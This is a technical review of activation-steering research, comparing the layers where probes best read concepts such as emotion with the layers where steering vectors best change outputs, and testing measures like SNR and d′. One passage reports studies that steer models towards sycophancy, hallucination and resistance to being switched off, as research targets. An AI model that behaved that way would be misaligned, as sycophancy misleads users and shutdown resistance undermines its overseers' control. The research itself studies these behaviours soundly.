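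## Emotion in models that read, see and hear: the best layer to read and the best layer to steer

In the late layers of some multimodal models, a probe can still read an object from the image positions even though steering at those positions no longer works. The best layer for reading a concept may therefore not be the best layer for steering it, but many researchers use probe accuracy to choose where to steer. *CoCoEmo* (2026), a method for controlling the emotion of synthetic speech, does so on the grounds that linear separability "naturally proxies steerability".

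Wang, Dang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using emotion because texts, voices and pictures can all convey it. They compared reading and steering at every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers), Phi-4-Multimodal (32) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36). They number layers from 0 and define depth as a layer's number divided by the highest layer number, so Qwen's last layer, layer 27, has a depth of 1.00.

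### How the experiment worked

The dataset has 375 samples: 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 images for each of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness. For each sample, Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over all token positions and whitened the result. They then trained a linear probe on one kind of input and tested it on another. Probes trained on recordings classified 55.8 per cent of the texts correctly, and probes trained on images 56.8 per cent, where chance is 20 per cent. A layer's main reading score is the average of its recording-to-text and image-to-text accuracies.

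This is a stricter test than linear separability because the same hyperplanes have to sort both recordings and texts by emotion. A layer could separate the emotions in text perfectly and still score badly if recordings separate along other directions. The "best layer to read" is therefore the layer where the boundaries for different kinds of input match most closely.

To steer, the team took the difference of means between the target emotion and neutral samples. The dataset has no neutral class, so the calm samples probably served as neutral. They removed the vector's components along the layer's top two principal components and scaled it to length 1, which gives v. While the model was generating text, they replaced each activation h with

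h + α‖h‖v,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α is 0.12. The shift is thus 12 per cent as long as the activation at every layer. They applied it at the end of the prompt and at each generated token. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

The main test used 30 neutral prompts and answers of up to 80 tokens. A separate emotion classifier estimated the probability that each answer expressed a given emotion, such as joy. The steering effect is the average probability with steering minus the average without it.

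The classifier's scores might be linked to the model being tested, so Wang and colleagues also had an independent model, GPT-5.5, rate answers to 150 prompts. Steering towards joy raised the probability of joy in these ratings by 0.25, while random vectors had almost no effect. Fluency hardly changed. The effects for sadness and anger were only about 0.02 each, so the evidence is clear only for joy.

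### One layer against four

The reading score in Qwen was highest at layer 27. The table shows what happened when the team steered towards joy there and elsewhere.

| Steered layers | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

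At layer 27, the joy vector did no better than a random one. Steering the four earlier layers together worked well, and it also worked when the prompt included a recording (+0.67) or a picture (+0.33). Wang and colleagues describe +0.549 as roughly 26 times +0.021.

That ratio compares steering four layers with steering one. It is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.10, which is within the interval, the ratio would be about 5.

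The like-for-like comparison is between layers 18 and 27, where the effect at layer 18 is about 7 times as large. Both intervals include zero, though layer 18's only just does. The difference between the two effects is 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the measurements are independent, so this test alone does not show that layer 18 is better.

Using layer 18 instead of layer 27 adds 0.13, and using four layers instead of layer 18 alone adds another 0.40. In absolute terms, the number of layers therefore matters more than their position, although Wang and colleagues argue that position accounts for most of the gap. Testing four late layers, such as 24 to 27, would separate the two factors better.

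Steering more layers does not always help. *First-Order Steering* (2026) studied writing styles such as the use of analogies. Steering all layers instead of one raised the average success rate from 64.7 to 81.2 per cent in a Qwen model, but only from 32.0 to 34.3 per cent in a Gemma model, and lowered it from 42.5 to 35.4 per cent in a Mistral model. Wang and colleagues also steered 12 pairs of layers in Qwen2.5-Omni. For joy, eight pairs had a larger effect than their two layers' separate effects added together, but for sadness six pairs did worse than the best single layer.

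### The sweep through all 28 layers

Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence that position matters when they steered each of Qwen's 28 layers on its own. They generated 100 texts for each combination of layer, emotion and steering strength, five from each of 20 prompts. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). It was close to zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27.

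If the scores vary as much as in the 30-prompt test, the standard error for joy at one layer is about 0.04, or somewhat more because the prompts repeat. The effect at layer 18 is then well above zero. Picking the highest of 28 values exaggerates it a little, but chance is unlikely to produce a smooth rise and fall across the layers. The sweep thus supports a real advantage for layers in the second half of the model over the last three, at least for joy, while the evidence for sadness is weak.

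The exact peak is less certain. For the three emotions together, Wang and colleagues place it at layer 18 at α = 0.08, layer 20 at α = 0.12, and layer 19 in a later analysis.

Before the sweep, the researchers decided that either of two results would show that reading and steering vary differently across layers. One was a correlation below 0.30 between the reading score and the steering effect across layers. The other was a distance of at least five layers between the two peaks. The correlation was 0.36 at the lower strength and 0.45 at the higher one, so neither met the first criterion. The peaks were nine and seven layers apart, which met the second criterion.

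The distance between peaks is unreliable when one of the curves is nearly flat. Qwen's reading score reaches 95 per cent of its maximum at layer 20. If the maximum is about 0.56, the remaining rise is at most 0.03, or three or four of the 125 texts. Layer 20 is almost as good for reading as layer 27, and a slightly different set of texts could move the peak by several layers. Layers 25 to 27 are readable but barely steerable, so the sweep shows that good readability is not enough for steering, though it does not show that the best layers for steering are hard to read.

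### Three models

The table compares the three models. The last column gives the effect of steering four layers at once towards joy.

| Model | Best layer to read (depth) | Best layer to steer (depth) | Correlation across layers | Effect of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 | +0.02 |

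The best layers to steer are between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way through the model, while the best layers to read range from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant and recommend using it to choose layers.

Three models are too few to establish such a rule. Three depths picked at random would fall within a range this narrow about 17 per cent of the time. MiniCPM is also weak evidence, because steering it at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 had no clear effect (the interval runs from −0.06 to +0.12). Its "best" layer may just be the highest point of a noisy curve. Without MiniCPM, the rule rests on two models whose best layers differ by a quarter of the model's depth.

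Still, the recommendation is a reasonable place to start a search. The text-only studies mostly found that steering worked best somewhat earlier, at relative depths between 0.25 and 0.56, and none found the last quarter of the layers best for steering a behaviour or an attitude.

### Readable, with layers to spare

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen for joy, anger and sadness. Up to layer 22, the word for the emotion typically ranked around 10,000th in the vocabulary. At layer 23 it jumped to first or second. They conclude that steering works best when the representation of the emotion is already stable but the output word is not yet settled. On this view, a vector added at layer 27 comes too late to change the word.

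The timing fits, but the reason is doubtful because the next word is not fixed before the softmax. Adding a vector at the last layer can always change the logits, and the last layer was the most effective one for changing LLaVA's answers. The vector at layer 27 must have been too weak to change the tone, or pointed in the wrong direction.

The direction may be part of the problem, because vectors for different emotions can be nearly the same at the last layer. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the vectors for 20 emotions at four depths of SmolLM2-1.7B. Their average cosine similarity was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.36 halfway, 0.41 at three-quarters and 0.93 at the last layer. With vectors that similar, adding the one for joy at the last layer would do nearly the same as adding the one for sadness. Wang and colleagues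 removed two principal components from their vectors, which should reduce this overlap but may not eliminate it.

They also propose a formula with two factors. Steering works at a layer if a probe can read the concept there and enough layers remain to act on it:

effect(l) ∝ max(0, p(l) − θ) × max(0, l_max − l − τ).

Here p(l) is the reading score at layer l, θ is the lowest useful score, l_max is the number of the last layer and τ is the number of later layers that do not count. If θ is 0.4, τ is 0 and the last layer is 27, then layer 12 with a reading score of 0.45 gets 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, layer 20 with 0.55 gets 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, and layer 27 gets zero whatever its reading score. The predicted peak is where the gain in readability no longer makes up for having fewer layers left.

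Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model. For Qwen, θ = 0.54 and τ = 0 put the predicted peak at layer 20, the same as the measured peak. For Phi-4, θ = 0.24 and τ = 14 put it at layer 16, one layer after the measured peak. These matches are weak evidence because each model has two adjustable parameters and only one measured peak to match. The values also differ greatly between the two models, so they could not be used to predict the peak for a new one.

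The fit for Qwen also seems to match the curve only at its peak. If the two transfer scores of 55.8 and 56.8 per cent are the highest for their curves, every layer before layer 20 has a reading score below 0.54. The formula then predicts no effect at layer 18, where steering towards joy worked best.

For MiniCPM, the best fit predicts a steering peak at layer 10, but the measured peak is at layer 19. No choice of θ and τ could have fixed this, because the predicted steering peak can never come later than the reading peak. After the layer with the highest reading score, the first factor never exceeds its value there and the second only shrinks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor sets the earliest layer at which steering can work in each model. Since MiniCPM barely responded to steering, there may also have been no real peak to predict.

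The formula always gives zero at the last layer, so it cannot apply to one-word answers like LLaVA's. It applies at most to concepts that affect the output through further computation, such as ownership of a square in Othello-GPT.

### Speech models

Results for speech models are similarly mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) trained probes for sex, age and accent at every layer of three speech recognisers with 24 layers each: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. Such systems make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, so the team tested whether steering one group's activations towards those of a group with fewer errors, for example from teenagers towards people in their forties, would reduce errors.

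A layer's probe accuracy was a good guide to the benefit of steering there for age in HuBERT, but useless for sex in Whisper. In Whisper, with difference-of-means vectors, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004, and the probe did best at layer 9 while steering did best at layer 23. In HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

However, the steering effects were very small. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues retested, steering never reduced the word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, the ranking of the layers can easily be due to chance. The word error rate also measures speech recognition rather than the steered concept, and steering a voice's representation so that a probe classifies it as older need not make the words easier to recognise.

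*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied emotion in a full-duplex speech model, which can listen and speak at the same time. Emotion was readable at all 32 layers, but the best layer depended on the pair of emotions. It was layer 11 for anger and surprise, with 92.5 per cent accuracy, and layer 27 for anger and happiness, with 76.7 per cent.

A probe also classified anger, happiness and surprise correctly about two-thirds of the time at layers 8 and 24, compared with one-third for guessing. But the steering vectors for the three emotions were very similar, which limited how well steering could produce one emotion rather than another. Very similar vectors can still be linearly separable. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly.

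The best layer to read also differed from the best layer to steer in LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026), a report on a 36-layer model that generates expressive speech. Probes for 40 emotion scores did best at layer 20, with an average R² of 0.43, compared with 0.26 at the final layer. Voice qualities such as timbre and pace were most readable at layer 12, with an R² of 0.82.

When LAION steered the model at layer 20, the speech became unintelligible. The word error rate rose from 0.09 to 1.14, more errors than the script had words. But even the weakest shift LAION tried was half as long as the activation, over four times the relative length that Wang and colleagues used. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether layer 20 is a good place to steer, and LAION lists weaker shifts as a next step.

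The same experiment shows why an emotion score needs a check on speech quality. The highest emotion score came from a vector meant to improve the recordings, applied at a strength that made the speech unintelligible.

### How a shift fades

Steering at several layers may work better than steering at one, partly because the remaining layers can undo a single shift, as in Othello-GPT. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read short stories and rate how happy, sad or angry each one was. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings well. The team then steered the model with the probes' weight vectors.

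Adding the vector for happiness at one layer raised the happiness reading there, but the rise disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings did not change. Steering layers 7 to 14 together had an effect that lasted to the output, but a difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer. Whether the effect fades therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as the number of layers steered.

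A similar correction occurs in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all the words over many steps. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered the representation of how far this process had advanced. Shifting it at layer 6 barely changed the probe readings in the final blocks, except when the shift was towards an extreme value.

Bourrel and colleagues found that the effect of steering faded in Wav2Vec2. When they steered male voices towards female ones at layer 4, the share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8.09 to 99.87 per cent. At the final layer, however, the share was 40.56 per cent with steering and 39.67 per cent without. In HuBERT, steering age at layer 12 still had a clear effect at the final layer, where the average probability of the target age group was 0.70 with steering and 0.32 without.

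The residual stream keeps every addition until a later layer cancels it, so we need to explain why the shift fades. Later layers may cancel the shift, as Bigelow and colleagues suggest. The shift may also remain in the stream while the later probes read the concept along a different direction. Or later layers may dilute the shift by spreading the probe scores more widely. If a vector moves a score by four standard deviations and the spread then grows fourfold, the same shift amounts to only one standard deviation.

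Unchanged information at other positions can also restore the original answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models a prompt with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and a second prompt with the same words in mismatched pairs. They then took the activation at the last token of the correct prompt and inserted it into the run on the mismatched prompt.

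Doing this at one layer produced less than 2 per cent of the gain from doing it at that layer and all later ones. The later layers could still attend to the mismatched examples. Steering vectors did work at a single layer, but the successful ones were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. One-layer steering may therefore work by outweighing later computation rather than by recreating the model's normal state.

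Some shifts persist better through later layers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's performance in mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by a vector at an early layer gradually became less uniform across tokens but kept a common direction through to the output. These vectors had an advantage over a probe's weights because they were trained for their effect on the final answer.

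### One word or a whole passage

Steering towards joy probably failed at layer 27 because tone depends on many words. Fading cannot be the cause, since no later layers remain to undo the shift.

Suppose a steering vector at the last layer adds 3 to the logit of "happy". If the model has to answer with one word and "happy" starts 2 below "sad", it ends up 1 above, and its probability rises from 12 to 73 per cent. In the middle of a story, "happy" might start 12 below the best next word. After steering it is still 9 below, so its probability is about 0.01 per cent. Adding 13 instead would make "happy" the most likely word at every such position, and the model would repeat it over and over.

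A vector added at the last layer can make many joyful words more likely, but, as with LLaVA's captions, it does so whether or not they fit the sentence. After a shift at layer 18, nine more layers can adapt it to the context and attend to the shifted activations at earlier positions. A shift at layer 27, the last layer, affects later positions only through the words the model has already generated.

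Sometimes a steering vector helps mainly by changing one word. Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". The vector gave more than half of the improvement from full training. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, recovered about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Starting with "To" evidently led the model to write a better solution without much further help.

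A steering vector applied at a late layer can redirect a factual sentence in the same way. When Billa steered OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from London towards Paris at layer 13 of 16, the model continued "The British government is based in" with "Paris, and the French government is based in Paris". Once the model has written "Paris", it is more likely to write about France. A joyful opening word constrains the next 80 tokens much less, because a story can begin happily and continue in any tone.

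## Whether stronger separation predicts better steering

In the emotion and speech experiments, probe accuracy did not reliably predict where steering works. Accuracy measures only the share of activations that fall on the correct side of a boundary. Other scores measure how far apart two classes are relative to their spread. Several recent studies have tested whether these scores predict which concepts and layers respond to steering.

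### Equal mean differences, unequal spreads

Suppose a researcher collects four pairs of two-entry activations, with and without a behaviour, for each of two behaviours:

| Pair | Compact: with | Compact: without | Spread out: with | Spread out: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (−1, −1) | (8, 4) | (−4, −4) |
| 2 | (5, −1) | (−1, 1) | (8, −4) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 4) | (4, −4) |
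| 4 | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, −4) | (4, 4) |

For both behaviours, the mean with the behaviour is (4, 0) and the mean without it is (0, 0), so both have the steering vector (4, 0). Suppose also that the model shows the behaviour when the first entry is above 2, halfway between the means.

For the compact behaviour, adding the vector once moves the first entries of the "without" activations from −1 and 1 to 3 and 5, so all four activations cross the boundary. For the spread-out behaviour, it moves them from −4 and 4 to 0 and 8. None crosses the boundary, because two still fall short and the other two were already across. Doubling the steering strength would bring the remaining two across. Steering can therefore still work when activations overlap, but it requires larger shifts, which have more side effects.

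Steering fails more seriously when the individual differences point in different directions. In pairs 3 and 4 of the spread-out behaviour, the differences are (−4, 8) and (−4, −8), which point partly away from the vector (4, 0). If the model responds to each prompt along that prompt's own difference, the vector makes the behaviour less likely on these two prompts. This could not happen if later layers scored every activation with the same linear function, because a fixed vector would then change every score by the same amount.

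### Three measures of separation

Write s for the difference-of-means vector and ‖s‖ for its length. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the squared length with the spread of the two classes:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two classes, each summed over all entries.

The discriminability index d′ considers only the line through the two class means. After projecting all activations onto this line, the researcher divides the distance between the means by the typical spread:

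d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋) / 2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected values and v₊ and v₋ their variances.

Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between s and the difference within each pair. In the example, the measures are:

| Measure | Compact | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 4 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 4 | 1 |
| Mean alignment | 0.83 | 0.19 |

SNR counts variation in every direction, including those unrelated to the behaviour, whereas d′ counts only variation along the line. Mean alignment depends on how the points are paired. If (8, 4) were paired with (4, 4), (0, 4) with (−4, 4) and so on, every difference would be (4, 0) and the alignment would be 1, but d′ would still be 1.

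### Vectors that push the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reason in the activations. Braun and colleagues used 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's attitudes and behaviour, and steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. They computed each vector from 250 pairs of activations, recorded at the answer token as in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments.

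On 500 new questions per dataset, the study measured how steering changed the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus that of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Datasets with higher mean alignment or higher d′ had larger effects and fewer questions on which the difference fell.

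Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well. With every prompt type, steering still moved the model the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of the questions.

Too little data is also an unlikely cause. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends this work, Braun found that most steering vectors changed little after the first 150 pairs. The activation differences for individual pairs were about equally long in all datasets, but they cancelled to different degrees when averaged into a steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four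 times as long in the least steerable ones.

This cancellation makes effect sizes harder to compare, because a shorter vector has a smaller effect at the same strength even if its direction is good. Part of the link between alignment and effect size therefore comes from vector length. The share of wrong-way changes mostly avoids this problem, because shortening a vector weakens its effect but does not normally reverse it. Alignment and d′ predict that share too, so they must capture something about the direction.

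### Six models and 38 datasets

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested two sizes each of three newer model families, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Their 38 datasets cover personality and attitudes (26), truthfulness (5) and safety (7). They computed the steering vector and the separation scores from one half of each dataset and tested steering on the other half. They measured steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against steering strength.

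They also tested two more complex measures. Manifold capacity is higher if the classes remain linearly separable after random projections to fewer dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences occupy. The table shows each measure's correlation with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer, with rank correlations in brackets.

| Measure | Range over six models, no controls | All models, controlling for layer | All models, controlling for dataset |
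|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 (0.62 to 0.79) | 0.74 (0.72) | 0.74 (0.56) |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 (0.64 to 0.81) | 0.68 (0.71) | 0.65 (0.56) |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 (0.54 to 0.66) | 0.60 (0.67) | 0.47 (0.40) |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 (−0.08 to 0.29) | 0.07 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.20) |

Manifold capacity is the closest of the four to linear separability itself, but the simpler SNR and mean alignment usually predict steerability better.

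To control for the layer, Bhattarai and Alhanai in effect subtract each layer's average from both quantities, which leaves the differences between datasets at the same layer. Controlling for the dataset instead leaves the differences between layers within a dataset, which are the relevant ones for choosing a layer. SNR is worse at ranking layers than at ranking concepts, as its rank correlation is lower when the dataset is controlled for, at 0.56 overall and between 0.43 and 0.70 in individual models.

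As in the earlier study, vector length may account for part of these correlations. For the personality and attitude datasets, squared vector length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. But length is not the whole explanation, because in the two Llama models its correlation with steerability was close to zero (−0.03 and 0.12), while SNR correlated at 0.70 and 0.65. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show how strong the correlations are without the effect of length.

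The best depth for steering also varied between models. Average steerability peaked at a normalised depth of about 0.4 in both Llama models, but at 0.92 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.94 in Qwen 3 4B. The Gemma and Qwen results differ from the usual finding that behaviours are best steered in the middle layers. The test may favour late layers because it measures the logits of a single answer token, which a vector added in a late layer can change directly, as in LLaVA.

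### A test with a known direction

The true direction of a behaviour is unknown in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations as sums of known feature vectors. One feature, v₀, was on average stronger in one class than in the other. Between 20 and 120 other features, chosen at random for each activation, served as noise. They computed the difference of means from 400 pairs, then measured π, its cosine similarity with v₀. Over 6,000 runs, π had a rank correlation of 0.91 with SNR and 0.90 with mean alignment. SNR correlated more weakly with the number of noise features (−0.33) and hardly at all with the overlap between feature vectors.

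Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR predicts steerability because it tracks how well the steering vector recovers the true direction. In this set-up, however, a close relationship follows almost from the definitions. Let Δ be the true difference along v₀, V the total variance of each class and n the number of pairs. Random noise adds about 2V/n to the squared length of the mean difference, so

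SNR ≈ Δ²/(2V) + 1/n and π² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + 2V/n).

Combining the two gives

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(n · SNR).

With 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.005 corresponds to a π of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.05 to about 0.97. Since n was the same in every run, a higher SNR should nearly always mean a higher π.

The simulation also leaves out a likely cause of failure in real models. Its noise features have the same distribution in both classes, so more data would eventually reveal the true direction. In a real dataset, another property may differ consistently between the classes. For example, the answer that shows the behaviour may usually have the same letter. Such a difference can produce a high SNR and a vector that points in the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai prevent this bias by assigning the letters at random, but others may remain.

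### Choosing a layer by d′

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested whether d′ can replace a search over layers. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B towards five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, resistance to being switched off, and preference for immediate rewards. A full search covered layers 10 to 31 at five steering strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model.

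The alternative is to compute d′ at each layer from the 300 training pairs and steer only at the layer where it is highest, which takes five runs. The team also tried the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the one that did best on 50 validation questions. They measured accuracy as the share of 50 test questions on which the model's answer showed the behaviour. Over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, steering at the single layer achieved a median of 83 per cent of the gain from the full search, and steering at the best of the three layers achieved 97 per cent.

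The single layer did much worse in some combinations than the medians indicate. It matched the full search in five combinations, but for hallucination in Llama it raised accuracy only from 0.36 to 0.48, compared with 0.80 for the full search. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at that layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference of only two questions.

Hundia and colleagues do not compare choosing a layer by d′ with always using the same middle layer. In Llama and Qwen, the best layer was between 11 and 18 for every behaviour except sycophancy in Llama, where it was 20. Always steering at layer 14 might therefore work almost as well. The search also left out the last quarter of Gemma's 42 layers, so it cannot show whether using d′ would lead to wrongly choosing late layers there.

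The team repeated the test with free-form answers, which GPT-4o-mini scored for the behaviour and for fluency. The results depended on which activations the team used to compute the vector and d′.

| Source of the activations | Gain with one layer | Gain with best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the tokens of the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

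d′ failed most clearly to predict steering when it was measured at the last token of the answer. In Qwen, d′ was highest between layers 24 and 30 for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, but steering worked best between layers 14 and 18. This resembles the gap between reading and steering emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni. d′ does not measure what the remaining layers do, so it cannot show that a layer is too late to steer well.

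d′ also cannot compare different ways of computing a vector. At the last token of the prompt, its highest values were between 15.6 and 29.3, compared with at most 6.9 for the average over the answer, yet steering was not clearly better. To get the two classes at this position, the team had put opposite instructions before the same questions. The high values may mostly show that the model distinguishes the two instructions.

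Some scores for choosing a layer do not reward clear separation between the classes. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, rewards it by scoring layers partly by B/(B + W), where B is the variance between the classes and W the variance within them. *TopoSteer* (2026) proposes a score based on how the individual differences connect to one another. It proves that if the class means stay fixed and the spread grows, LayerNavigator's ratio falls but the new score rises, so the two would rank such layers in opposite orders. The proof does not show which score better predicts steering.

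### Why accuracy may fail to rank layers

One explanation for the advantage of d′ is that accuracy has a ceiling. If both classes are normally distributed with equal spread along the line, a boundary halfway between the means classifies a fraction Φ(d′/2) of activations correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 99.9% |
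| 10 | 99.99997% |

Accuracy on 100 test activations would usually be 100 per cent both for a layer with d′ = 6 and for one with d′ = 10, although the second separates the classes much more widely. In the multiple-choice experiments of Hundia and colleagues, the highest d′ was between 5 and 10 for three of the five behaviours, so accuracy would hardly differ among the best layers for each of them. For the other two, sycophancy and resistance to being switched off, the highest d′ was only 1.7 to 2.5. Accuracy is well below 100 per cent at those values, so ranking layers by accuracy should work about as well as ranking them by d′.

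The speech results of Bourrel and colleagues fit this explanation, but they cover only two cases, both with very small steering effects. Accuracy did not predict steering in Whisper, where the probe for sex scored 0.94 out of 1 at its best layer. It was a better predictor in HuBERT, where the probe for age still misclassified 18 per cent of teenagers at one of its best layers. Billa's uniformly accurate probes are weaker evidence because their group sizes were unequal.

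Braun's thesis prefers d′ to measures of overlap for a similar reason, which is that d′ still measures the gap between classes once they no longer overlap. The thesis also shows that separation along a fitted direction can mean little. Even datasets that were hard to steer separated completely along the direction of a trained classifier, though they overlapped along the difference-of-means line. Each plot contained 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and the classifier had been trained on the same activations. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of 1,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions.

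None of these studies ranks the same layers by both probe accuracy and d′, so the ceiling is a plausible but unproven explanation. The direction could matter just as much, because a probe can use any direction that separates the classes, while researchers measure d′ along the direction they add. Measuring accuracy and d′ along both directions at every layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

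d′ has a bias of its own when researchers compute it from the activations that produced the vector. Suppose two groups of 300 activations come from the same distribution, spread equally over 200 dimensions. Their means will still differ by chance, and d′ along the line between them will be about 1.2. This could make up a sizeable part of the values of 1.7 to 2.5 for the weaker behaviours. Using separate activations for the vector and for d′ would avoid it.

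### Behaviours that do not fit the pattern

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and the expression of the steered behaviour in free-form text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. With 50 behaviours, a true correlation of 0.7 would almost never give such a low value by chance, so differences between the studies must explain the disagreement.

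Their measure of separation is probably one of them. It is the raw difference between positive and negative examples, not divided by the spread, so it would give the compact and spread-out behaviours in the example above the same score. Bas and Novak also found that the raw difference shrank when they used more examples, even though steering improved. The formula for noise predicts this shrinkage, because chance differences lengthen a vector computed from few examples. They also measured the outcome differently, as the level of the behaviour after steering rather than the change.

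In these results, how well steering worked still depended on the type of behaviour. Steering towards personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly higher than asking the model directly, which scored 87.9. For imitating famous people such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and asking scored 89.1. Activations for such imitations may be easy to tell apart from others, but a fixed vector probably cannot supply the biographical facts that each answer needs.

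Hallucination is a clearer case of strong separation with weak steering. Its highest d′ was between 5 and 6 in all three models that Hundia and colleagues studied. The position of an answer's activation along the line also distinguished hallucinations from other answers almost perfectly. Yet steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved 27 to 63 per cent of the possible gain. Steering at other layers worked much better, so the behaviour could be steered.

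Multiple-choice results also predict individual free-form answers poorly. For the three behaviours with high d′, the projection of the chosen answer's activation reliably showed whether steering had succeeded on multiple-choice questions, but the same check gave inconsistent results across models and behaviours in free-form text.

Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, caution that their correlations do not prove causation. If a model represents a behaviour consistently along one direction, that might produce both clear separation and reliable steering without either causing the other. A practical test would be to compute vectors from well-aligned and poorly aligned pairs in the same dataset, scale them to equal length and compare their effects on the same questions.

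Another approach is to start steering and predict from the first few generated tokens whether it will succeed. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that does this using features of the activations at those tokens, including how the steering effect spreads across layers and positions. Its training data came from 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. On new concepts, its macro-F1 score was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Unlike d′, the classifier's features reflect how later layers respond to the vector, but obtaining them requires running the steered model.
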